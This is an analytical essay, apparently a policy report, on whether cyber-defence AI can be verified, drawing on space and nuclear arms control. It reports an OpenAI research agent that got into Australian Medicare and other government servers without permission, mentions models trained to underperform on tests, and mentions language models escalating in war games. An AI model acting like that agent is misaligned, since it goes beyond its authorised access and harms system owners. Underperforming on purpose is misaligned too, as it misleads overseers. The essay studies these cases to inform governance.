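| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the models' results as a rapid advance since April. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. Its chief executive said he had expected this one to hold "for a lot longer".

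The test was easier than a real attack in three ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A security team might have noticed an intruder over 15 hours.

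The firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, which avoids some of the doubts about simulations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on its easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on its hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top grade, "Elite". (GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the grades are probably rough.)

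The institute said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI uses that rating for a model that can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets by itself. Zero Energy is good evidence of this second ability, although the target was simulated.

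The same results are good news for defenders, because at the median price a company could have GPT-6.2 Astra test its network by attacking it every week for less than $9,000 a year. The rating measures what the model can do, so it would be the same even if every customer used the model for repairs.

### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a model delays wider access to its capabilities, and the length of the delay depends mainly on how soon open-weight models catch up. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

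If that gap holds, open-weight models would have reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview in October or November 2026, and would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, by about May or June 2027. These dates are rough, because the gap could change and a single figure for cyber ability leaves out a lot of variation. Theft of a closed model's weights would end the delay immediately.

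Six months is long enough to protect some systems but not others, because a patch protects a machine only after it is installed. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive a patch each month, as might happen with phones that update themselves, fewer than 2 per cent are still vulnerable after six months. If only a tenth receive it each month, which is more like old equipment in a hospital or factory, 53 per cent are still vulnerable. Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw, by comparing the program before and after the repair. A restricted release that produces many patches could therefore put owners who are slow to install them at greater risk for a while.

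Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An intruder who crashes a system by mistake can move on to another, but a hospital that lets software change its live network has to be sure that its machines will still work. By then, software makers had issued patches at record rates, and officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The rise that the NCSC reported in November involved familiar flaws. Attackers were using cheap open-weight models or buying access to closed ones from illegal resellers, and the NCSC said these tools gave them no new capability. Keeping the best models from the public would have done little to stop them.

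Restricted release is still worthwhile for the most widely used software, whose makers can repair it quickly and whose users mostly install updates. But it does not prove that the chosen organisations use the model only for repairs. A foreign government that learned of Project Glasswing would know that selected organisations had a model unusually good at exploiting software. To find out what they did with it, the government would have to rely on their word or its own spies.

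### Missile defence as a contrasting case

Missile defence also uses software for protection, but much of the system is visible. *The GPT Dilemma*, an OpenAI paper (Hickey, 2024), uses the American Aegis system as an example. Aegis relies on narrow machine learning and can stop short- and medium-range missiles, but would do badly against longer-range ones. Hickey says that Vladimir Putin supported an Aegis deployment in 2009 because it posed little threat to Russian missiles. Russia could therefore infer something about American intentions from the system's limits.

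The signal was less clear than Hickey suggests. In 2008, the United States had used Aegis to destroy the satellite USA-193, after engineers modified the software of both Aegis and its missile. A system built for a narrow defensive job had become an anti-satellite weapon, largely through changes that no foreign observer could see.

More general AI would make such changes easier. Hickey expects that a model able to predict the path of one kind of missile might do the same for others, which would weaken the signal that a narrow system sends. The interceptor would still limit what the software could do, because better predictions do not give a short-range missile more fuel. Other governments can also count launchers and radars, but protective AI for cyber defence needs no similar equipment that they could count.

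### The prediction that AI arms control will fail

Vaynman and Volpe predicted in 2023 that efforts to control military AI through treaties would face insurmountable problems. They based this prediction on distinguishability and integration, the two properties they used to explain the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons.

Their first premise is that military AI systems will look like peaceful ones. Any sign of what a system is for would lie deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Their second premise is that AI will spread through almost everything armies and companies do, so a government that let inspectors see its algorithms might reveal something about unrelated weapons or products. States would therefore refuse the intrusive inspections needed to check a system's purpose.

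The argument is good, but the evidence for it is weaker than the word "insurmountable" implies. Vaynman and Volpe left supporting technologies out of their historical test, yet in their conclusion they describe AI as a technology that enables many other capabilities, which sounds much like the group they excluded. The test is therefore only an indirect guide to AI as a whole. It is a better guide to AI for hacking, since cyber weapons are in the theory's "dead zone" for agreements.

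Vaynman and Volpe also hold other factors equal throughout, and say that technology does not determine whether states cooperate. Their method therefore does not support a prediction that AI treaties will fail regardless of what governments want.

### Telling one use of AI from another

Hickey accepts most of the first premise but argues that the difficulty varies with the stage of a model's development. Data, algorithms and computing power reveal little about purpose, although computing power is somewhat easier to track. A trained model becomes harder to classify as it becomes more general. Once a developer builds the model into a system, any attached military hardware is much easier to recognise. How a government deploys the system can also help, if the military and civilian versions are specialised for different work.

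One of Hickey's measures compares a model's military and civilian progress. If an improvement of x per cent in its civilian abilities improves its military abilities by y per cent, the ratio is y/x. When the ratio is close to 1, civilian progress is also military progress, so an observer can learn little from seeing only one. In 2024 Hickey thought the ratio was low, because armed forces had barely begun to use general models. For cyber work in 2026 it is probably close to 1, since finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or to attack it.

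Hickey suggests four ways to make military uses easier to distinguish:

- States could agree on red lines, such as a ban on models that can copy themselves.
- They could share information, including the results of tests on each other's models.
- They could monitor each other from a distance with satellites and sensors, and use AI to sort the data.
- They could limit the weapons that AI may control.

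The last of these is the most promising for missiles, drones and other physical weapons, because it bases the rule on something inspectors can see. It does nothing for cyber defence, and a red line doesn't help much there either, because a ban on finding and exploiting flaws would stop the protective work along with the attacks.

Hickey argues that observers should first establish whether a use is military or civilian, and then whether it is offensive or defensive. A deeper problem with applying this approach to protective AI is that the first question may not be worth asking in cyber defence. An army might be harmlessly repairing its own payroll software, while a criminal gang that locks up a hospital's records is a civilian user. The more important question is whether the target's owner agreed, and observers can't determine that from the model or from whether its user is military.

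### Inspecting without learning secrets

The strongest reply to the second premise comes from engineering. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues asked which AI agreements states could check even under bad conditions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly increase what a given amount of computing could achieve. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to regulate even that work in detail.

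They sorted possible agreements into five families and estimated how well states could verify an example of each, with two examples for regulation:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
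| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They conclude from this that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, though some would first need heavy investment. They also find that agreements on mobile devices in sensitive fields, especially weapons, face severe political obstacles, and that research and policy work done now could make later agreements cheaper and safer to check.

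The row on data centres is the hardest to believe, because data centres hold the secrets that Vaynman and Volpe expect states to protect. Harack and colleagues propose to check the computing without showing it to anyone. As a data centre works, its hardware produces a short string, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data. The string doesn't reveal the data, but it won't match if the operator later presents different data.

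The operator then sends the real data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and inspected. Software there checks whether the data match the fingerprints and whether the computing followed the agreed rules. The inspecting state learns only the results.

Some advanced chips can already produce these commitments. New devices on the cables between machines might also do so, and engineers might be able to design, build and install them in as little as several months. Adding features to the chips themselves would take years, and nobody can fully examine a finished chip without destroying it.

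If this worked, it would seriously weaken the second premise, because inspections would no longer have to expose unrelated secrets, even with AI in wide use. But nobody has yet built such a system at scale or defended one against a determined state, so for now the idea shows only that the trade-off between checking and secrecy may be less fixed than the theory assumes.

Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about cyber weapons. They concede in a footnote that robust agreements about creating these weapons are infeasible because states can develop and stockpile them in secret, and that victims often cannot discover who attacked them. Their study is the most optimistic of these, but they agree with Vaynman and Volpe about cyber weapons, the technology closest to protective AI.

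Daley (2026), in the *War on the Rocks* article *Proving the Negative*, doubts that engineering can settle the matter at all. Daley argues that with AI, the problems of detecting cheating and protecting secrets make each other worse. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which makes the other state less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other state use this doubt to demand closer inspection, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

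Better AI speeds up the cycle because it can infer more from the same data. An analyst who combines a monthly total of chip use with satellite images, hiring records and electricity use might work out when a laboratory will finish its next model, even though the total seems harmless on its own. Analysts in 2030 could learn still more from stored data.

Daley's remedy is "filterability". The inspected state should be able to confirm what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, so that it need not trust inspectors to ignore what they were not supposed to see. Daley regards filterability as unproven against a hostile state. Harack and colleagues want something similar from their neutral data centre.

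Sensor data also cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. By early 1963 the dispute over inspections for a complete nuclear test ban had narrowed to a Soviet offer of three a year and an American demand for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much risk to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist.

Daley's argument depends on both governments wanting an agreement. He assumes that each values early warning about the other's progress more than it values surprise. A country that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have no reason to take part, even with better verification.

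### Checking computing power

Verifying AI can mean checking where the computing power is and how much of it a project uses, what a model can do, or what people do with it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat these as separate problems, and the methods for checking computing power are the most advanced.

Inspectors could start now by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Later, they could check each chip's location by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds can be at most 300 km from the server. A cheat could defeat this check by extracting the secret key that identifies the chip and putting that key in another device near the server.

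An inspector who knows where the chips are may still not know what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator account for enough chip time to show that too little remains for a forbidden training run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty bans runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A forbidden run would take about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has about 88 million chip-hours a year, so its operator needs to account for only 21 per cent of them. If ten such centres could train a model together, their operators would have to account for 92 per cent of the combined chip-hours, which is why training across many sites worries people who work on verification.

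Another proposal is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast links inside it and a very slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data. Training a large model across many groups would be slow, because the groups would have to exchange huge files of updates. If each exchange came to 200 gigabytes and the outside link carried 10 megabytes a second, each one would take more than five hours.

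These methods could give warning that a rival was training a powerful new model, which is why Daley thinks monitoring training runs is defensible. A large run needs a lot of chips and electricity, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms achieve more with less computing and an existing model can gain abilities by spending longer on each problem.

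The methods are almost no help for cyber defence. An attack with a finished model takes very little computing (the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy was $168), and it would be easy to carry out over a link designed to allow only text.

### Checking abilities

A government might instead ask to test a foreign model. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: confirming that the tested model is the one the other side actually uses, keeping each side's secrets from the other, and making sure the tests measure the right things. Secure areas on modern chips can help with the first two by running only software that both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could resist a well-funded state and consider the science of testing immature.

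Hickey proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after a treaty that let states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. States would test each other's models under agreed procedures, probably starting among allies. Testing publicly available models would reveal few secrets because anyone can already run them. Secret military models would be much harder to include, since even a high score could reveal to a rival an important ability that a government might want to hide, such as finding mobile missile launchers.

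Tests are better at proving that a dangerous ability exists than at proving that it doesn't. A model that has broken into Zero Energy 12 times can do it, but a model that does badly in a test may still be dangerous. Its developer could have trained it to underperform, or inspectors could have given it too little time or the wrong tools.

Even a perfect test of a protective AI's abilities would not show whether it is meant for defense or attack, because defenders also need a model that can find and exploit flaws. Honest and dishonest operators would both present models with high scores. Ability tests are still useful for deciding which models need strict security and close supervision.

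### Checking use

The remaining task is to check how people use the model, and how hard that is depends heavily on who runs it. When a company keeps a model in its own data centres, it can see every request and suspend a customer who appears to be attacking someone. Once the weights are public, nobody can see most of what people do with them. Scher and Thiergart's most promising suggestion for monitoring use is therefore to keep the weights inside a data centre and watch that data centre closely. They warn that this is hard because the monitoring must cover every running copy. Most of the methods they discuss need years of research before they can be used.

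They also consider interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which could work much sooner. An engineer may know that a supposed repair team has been breaking into foreign networks, even if the chips and test scores don't reveal it. Interviews and whistleblowing are among the few methods that can produce direct evidence of intent, although a secretive government can do a lot to keep its engineers quiet.

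A company's records have limits too. They may show that a model examined a particular program, but the examination was an intrusion unless the program's owner had asked for it. An inspector therefore needs to know who owned the system and what they had agreed to, and that information is usually held elsewhere. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could confirm that the computing followed a rule, but someone would still have to supply a trustworthy list of the systems each operator was allowed to enter.

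An operator's honest purpose does not guarantee harmless behaviour either. Martin reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, AI models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real computer systems, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. The testers wanted to measure the models, but an outsider who saw only the intrusion could easily have taken it for an attack.

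Vaynman and Volpe advise governing behaviour instead of capabilities. This is often practical in orbit, where trackers can see one satellite approach another, but a cyberattack may go unnoticed for months. Daley adds that discovering a violation after someone has trained and copied a model "provides information, not a warning".

Inspecting the records of protective AI before the flaws they list are patched would make the disclosure problem unusually severe. A company that uses AI to secure its software accumulates a list of serious flaws it has not yet repaired, and few documents would be more useful to an attacker. The company could safely show the list to a foreign inspector only after most users had installed the patches, and by then any misuse of the same flaws might be months old.

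## Which space practices could work for protective AI

Nobody can yet reliably check what a protective AI is for, so rules about its conduct matter more. States have argued about such rules for satellites for decades, and some of the practices they have tried or proposed could serve as precedents for AI. They would be precedents only by analogy, because no rule about satellites binds anyone who runs an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision).

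A practice that worked in space because certain conditions held should also work for AI wherever those conditions hold. If a practice failed in space because something was missing, and AI lacks the same thing, it will probably fail again.

This kind of argument can mislead, because people may be wrong about why a practice worked or overlook a difference that matters. A practice might also work for AI even if a condition it relied on in space is missing. For example, a satellite's flight plan is credible because anyone with a good radar can check it. Radar can't be used to check an AI operator's plans, but some other record might be. Several of the space practices are also still mostly proposals. China, Russia and the United States have never followed a general rule of consent, for instance, so the evidence about consent comes mainly from servicing companies.

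An invented case can help test the practices. A government agency in one country runs an AI agent that looks for vulnerable computers. The agent finds a flaw in the network of a hospital in another country, enters through it, installs a patch and leaves. The hospital didn't ask for this. The agency means well and the patch is a good one. But if the hospital's security staff notice the intrusion, they see that an unknown foreign program got in and changed their software. The patch doesn't prove good intent, because some criminals also fix the flaw they came in through, to keep rivals out.

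### How AI systems differ from satellites

| | Satellites | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Thousands, and others can observe each launch | Unknown, because one model can run as many copies at once |
| Tracking | Radars and telescopes follow them without the owner's help | The operator and the target hold most of the records |
| Copying | A second satellite needs another factory order and another launch | Anyone who has the weights can copy the file |
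| Speed | Usually days or weeks to reach a target | Hours or less, from almost anywhere |
| Operators | Governments and licensed companies | Mostly private companies, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
| Damage from a mistake | Debris can endanger every operator in the orbit | Usually falls on the target and its users |

The most important difference between satellites and AI agents is probably that agents can be copied. A satellite that attacks one target has used up propellant and revealed itself, while an agent that has worked out how to enter one hospital can enter a thousand more that have the same equipment. Copying also multiplies honest mistakes. If a patch crashes one hospital network in 500, a technician who installs it at a single hospital will probably never see the fault, but an agent that installs it in 5,000 hospitals overnight will crash about ten networks.

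The last row affects what states gain from a rule. A government that blows up a satellite endangers its own spacecraft, so it has a selfish reason to stop. An attack on a foreign hospital normally doesn't harm the attacker's own hospitals. The main exception is self-spreading software. In 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for it.

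Satellites and AI also differ legally. Koskina (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Space Law*, shows that the space treaties of the 1960s and 1970s deal with tangible, man-made objects and do not mention "technology" as such. Much of the treaties' usefulness depends on this, because a state registers an object, keeps jurisdiction over it and pays for damage it causes. When a model runs in several data centres at once, a government has nothing comparable to register. The Outer Space Treaty also makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space, and no treaty does the same for AI companies.

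### The Medicare breach

Something close to the hospital case happened in June 2026, although the agent was not trying to repair anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got the server to carry out its instructions without a password and retrieved both public and non-public data.

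OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept its access. But the agent had read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent reached four Australian government systems in all.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, as Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported. The documents show where the time went:

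| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | About 29 days |
| From the email until the agency's staff saw it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email until the prime minister's office heard | Nine days |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI had recorded that anything was wrong. After a separate incident in July, the company began reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and it found the breach during that review. The next four weeks are harder to excuse. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports the company's explanation that it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account.

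The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email on a Friday afternoon. On the following Monday, they began testing whether the flaw was real. The government then ordered a review of its own arrangements as well as OpenAI's conduct. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, covers reporting duties for AI companies, criminal offences, and how agencies share information in an emergency.

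### Advance notice

For notice of an approach in orbit to be useful, it must arrive early enough for the target's operator to act, the sender must know what its craft will do, and the operator must read the message. The first condition is fairly easy to meet because most long approaches take days.

AI systems move too fast for the same arrangement. If an agent told the hospital at midnight that it would enter at one o'clock, the hospital could do almost nothing with the warning. Services Australia needed nearly 36 hours to see an email, while GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of about 15 hours to break into the hardest test network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. For the warning to be useful, the sender would have to wait for an answer, which would turn the notice into a request for consent.

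A more useful notice would tell the hospital about the flaw. Security researchers already follow a common practice called coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a patch, often 90 days, before telling the public. The agency could send a description of the flaw and a tested patch to both the hospital and the software's maker. The hospital's own technicians could then install the patch at a safe time, and the agent would have no reason to enter.

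Anyone who intercepts a warning about a security flaw learns how to break in, a risk that warnings of a satellite's approach mostly don't carry. The warning therefore has to go privately to the right person. Many organisations already publish a file on their websites, called security.txt, that says whom to contact about flaws. The address is useful only if somebody monitors it, and an agency that sent thousands of machine-written reports a day would overwhelm the people reading them. The agency would have to check its agent's findings and report the worst ones first.

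Giving notice therefore carries over well to AI if operators give notice of the flaw rather than the visit. But this depends on the operator controlling its agent. OpenAI could not have warned Australia in June, because nobody at the company knew what the agent was about to do.

### Consent before acting on another's system

Consent works for servicing companies and debris missions because they have time to ask, and the object they approach usually has an identifiable owner with the authority to agree. The practice does not cover military inspection craft.

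A hospital meets these conditions better than many satellites do. It has a known owner, a telephone number and staff who know which computers run the medicine pumps. Consent is still a proposed rule in orbit, but most countries already make it a crime to enter someone else's computer without permission.

Permission would also make the repair safer. In 2003 someone released Welchia, a program that spread uninvited from computer to computer, removed a malicious program named Blaster and then tried to install Microsoft's patch. It generated so much traffic that it slowed or blocked some of the networks it was meant to clean. Even if an uninvited repair went perfectly, the hospital's staff could not take a stranger's word that it was harmless. They would have to examine every machine the agent could have reached and perhaps rebuild some of them.

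The best argument for patching a hospital's systems uninvited is that criminals may exploit the flaw first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals have a 10 per cent chance of exploiting it within a month. Waiting three days for the hospital to answer then adds a risk of about 1 per cent. If an uninvited patch has a 3 per cent chance of stopping a machine that patients depend on, and the two kinds of damage are equally serious, waiting is safer. But if criminals are already breaking into half of all vulnerable hospitals every three days, patching immediately is safer.

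So a consent rule needs some provision for emergencies, but the foreign agency shouldn't be the one to decide when an emergency has begun. It would be judging its own case, and a spy agency would also claim that patients were in danger. The hospital's own government could give permission instead. In April 2021 the FBI, with a court's authorisation, removed malicious software from hundreds of American email servers without first asking their owners. It deliberately left the underlying flaw for the owners to patch. A foreign agency could take its evidence to the national cyber security centre in the hospital's country, which could use whatever powers the law there gives it.

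Hospitals and other organisations could also consent in advance by publishing a machine-readable list of what visiting agents may do. A list might allow agents to test the public website but not to access the systems behind it. This resembles the suggestion that states list the dead objects in orbit that any licensed operator may inspect. The practice would suit agents better than satellites, because an agent can check the list in a fraction of a second before it acts.

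Requiring consent is the practice with the strongest case for AI, even though the major space powers have never accepted it in orbit. It won't stop a government that wants to spy, but it removes the excuse that the government's agent was there to protect. If well-meaning operators always ask, an agent that enters a hospital without permission is much more likely to be hostile, and the hospital can treat it as hostile.

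### Bans on observable acts

The pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests depends on radar being able to detect the debris, whatever the test was for, and on the debris harming the country that made it along with everyone else.

The first condition holds for some acts by AI agents. A hospital knows at once if its records disappear or its pumps stop, but it may never notice an agent that enters its network, copies a file and leaves. Victims could therefore report violations of a ban on disrupting hospitals, while a ban on entering their systems would often go unenforced. Even when victims notice a disruption, they may not know who caused it, whereas countries can usually link debris from a missile test to a launch they tracked.

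Koskina proposes a treaty on AI in space based on this principle. A mandatory annex would list forbidden results, including debris, the suppression of signals and uncontrolled autonomous attacks, and the treaty would avoid defining AI or limiting the technology. She takes the idea partly from environmental law, which often regulates outcomes. Her approach has an advantage for cyber defence, because an inspector can learn very little from the model but can check whether a hospital lost its records. The item on uncontrolled autonomous attacks is less convincing, because an outsider would have to find out whether anyone was in control.

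Under a ban on results, whether the agency broke the rule in the hospital case would depend on luck. The same patch, installed with the same care, would break the rule only if it happened to stop a pump. That is an acceptable way to decide who pays for the damage, since the agency chose to take the risk. But it is a poor way to decide whether the agent should have gone in, so a ban on results would have to accompany a consent rule.

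The second condition is mostly missing. A state can disrupt foreign hospitals without harming its own, so it gives something up when it promises to stop. In 2015 a UN expert group that included China, Russia and the United States agreed on a voluntary norm against knowingly damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. A state that breaks this norm can often deny it, unlike a state that tests a missile.

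Self-spreading software comes closest to meeting both conditions. When a program copies itself across networks, many unconnected victims can collect samples of it, and its author may not be able to stop it from spreading at home. A ban on releasing AI agents that spread themselves without permission would be the nearest equivalent to the missile-test pledge, and it should include agents that spread to make repairs. Other bans on observable acts would work less well for AI than they do in orbit.

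### Independent observation

Outsiders could follow Kosmos 2612 without Russia's help because anyone with the right equipment can detect the light and radar signals that a satellite reflects, and because its orbit passes over many countries.

Nothing similar happened in the Medicare case. Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, which had found it by searching its own records. OpenAI held the best evidence and had the most to lose from publishing it, and the breach might still be secret if the company had kept quiet.

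Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the same gap by comparing AI with nuclear inspection. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and the two looked alike from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, and experts from both countries could check the reading against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable instrument for AI. Researchers can partly work out what goes on inside a model, but not well enough to produce evidence that every expert would accept.

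That is a fair description of models, but the hospital needs evidence of what the agent did, which is easier to produce. To provide it, an operator could have its agent identify itself with a digital signature whenever it connects to a network, and could send a sealed copy of the agent's activity log to an outside body at the time. The hospital could then compare that log with its own records. If the log listed one patched file and the hospital's records listed six changed ones, the agency would have to explain the difference. The comparison would expose omissions only where the hospital had kept good records.

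Copying gives observers one advantage, because a large campaign is much harder to hide than a single intrusion. Suppose each hospital has only a 5 per cent chance of noticing an uninvited agent. If the agent enters 100 hospitals, and their chances are independent, at least one will notice 99.4 per cent of the time. But the hospitals have to report what they see to someone who can connect the cases. They also need different security systems, because an agent that can get past one copy of a product can probably get past the others.

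Security companies are the closest equivalent to the firms that track satellites, and they already do some of this work. They see inside thousands of customers' networks and publish reports on attacks. Their evidence is harder for others to check, though, because a security company can't see inside the networks of a rival's customers, while a satellite-tracking firm can check a rival's report with its own radar.

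Independent observation as practiced in orbit does not carry over to AI. Cooperative operators could build a partial substitute by signing their agents, which would help an honest agency prove what it had done in the hospital. This would not expose an operator that wanted to hide, because it would leave its agent unsigned.

### Direct channels for incidents

A phone call about a satellite helps if each side knows whom to call and the caller can do something about the satellite. The Incidents at Sea Agreement also shows the value of regular contact, because naval officers met every year even when nothing serious had happened.

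In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel of this kind for AI, along with a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House announced both in a fact sheet after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both from the Chinese side. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

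Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The announcements show how easily the two could misunderstand each other. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while Xinhua's report used "artificial intelligence" throughout. That difference is minor, but a disagreement over what counts as an "incident" would matter a good deal. An American official might think the word covers only an agent that has escaped its operator's control, while a Chinese official might include any foreign agent in a Chinese hospital.

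In the hospital case, an early call could do a lot of good. The agency's government would say which network the agent had entered, what it had changed and that it had stopped. The hospital's government might well doubt a claim of good intentions, but it could check the rest, especially if the caller handed over the agent's log and offered to stop all its agents from contacting the country's networks for a week. A hostile government would be reluctant to make that offer, so making it would be some evidence of good intentions.

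The call has to come before the other side reacts, and that may become harder as governments let software handle the reaction. Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment in which researchers put five language models in charge of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. A second study found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. All of these models are well behind today's, and a war game is very different from running a hospital's firewall, so the results are only a reason for caution. A state that automates its response to intrusions should at least ensure that a person can halt that response after a telephone call.

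The Medicare breach exposes a bigger weakness, which is that a line between governments carries only what governments know. A private company knew about the breach for four weeks before it told the Australian government. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Australia's acting prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese hospital, the news would have to pass from the company to the US government, then to the Chinese government, and then to the hospital. The last of those steps took nine days within Australia alone.

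Companies therefore need a duty to report when their agents enter a system without permission. A reasonable deadline would be 24 hours after the company has good reason to think this has happened. The first report could be incomplete, since a false warning harms the recipient much less than four weeks of not knowing. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, which may include such a duty. In *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, White reports that OpenAI has tightened its internal rules in the meantime.

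The channel should also carry ordinary messages. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Cold War experience supports this. The hotline of 1963 was for crises, but from 1988 the superpowers also ran a pair of centres that exchanged routine notices of missile launches, so the staff on each side were used to hearing from the other. An AI channel could start with reports of minor mistakes, such as an agent accidentally entering a foreign university's network and then leaving.

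Direct channels are the easiest of the five practices to carry over to AI, because they require no agreement about what an AI system is for. They would not have shortened the first 54 days of the Medicare case, though, because only better monitoring inside OpenAI could have done that.

### Is space too poor a model?

One obvious objection to taking advice from space governance is its poor record on arms control. The three attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 all failed. The US Air Force secretary has since said that the United States has weapons in space, and the US commander in the Pacific says that China has fired a weapon from a satellite. West and Doucet (2022), in *A Security Regime for Outer Space*, a study for Project Ploughshares, concede that more than 40 years of UN efforts on space arms control "have largely failed".

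The political theorist Colin Gray, whom West and Doucet quote, went further and called arms control in general "either impossible or unimportant", because hostile states cannot agree to limits and friendly ones don't need them. They reply that Gray confused politics with strategy, but their own examples are a better answer. In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union, still bitter rivals, promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's missiles. The promise was possible because both sides needed the satellites, and it was important because the missile limits depended on them. An equivalent promise for AI would be not to interfere with the other side's incident channel or the systems both sides use for monitoring.

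The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons also offer lessons for AI, but those lessons depend on why the talks failed. If they failed because nobody could tell a weapon from a repair craft, governments should spend money on ways of checking AI. But if they failed because the Reagan administration wanted interceptors in orbit, better checking will achieve little as long as governments want to use AI to attack. Both causes probably mattered, so anyone planning an AI agreement should expect both problems.

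Most of the failed efforts also tried to ban objects. Narrower rules, such as the terms that servicing companies agree with their customers, did better. None of the five practices requires states to agree on what counts as a weapon. West and Doucet reach a similar view after coding the contents of 56 arms-control agreements. They find that rules on behaviour can complement rules on hardware, that verification is only one of several tools, and that states need not trust each other before they start. Because the study looks mainly at agreements that exist, it is weak evidence about why others never came about, but it does show that rivals have managed each of these things somewhere.

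### Borrowing from nuclear arms control

Most writers who look for precedents for military AI turn to nuclear weapons rather than space. Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons: the danger is of a similar size, the superpowers left a long record of checking each other's promises, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas. The second reason is a good one, and such a record is the main thing that space lacks. The third explains why the comparison is popular but doesn't show that it fits.

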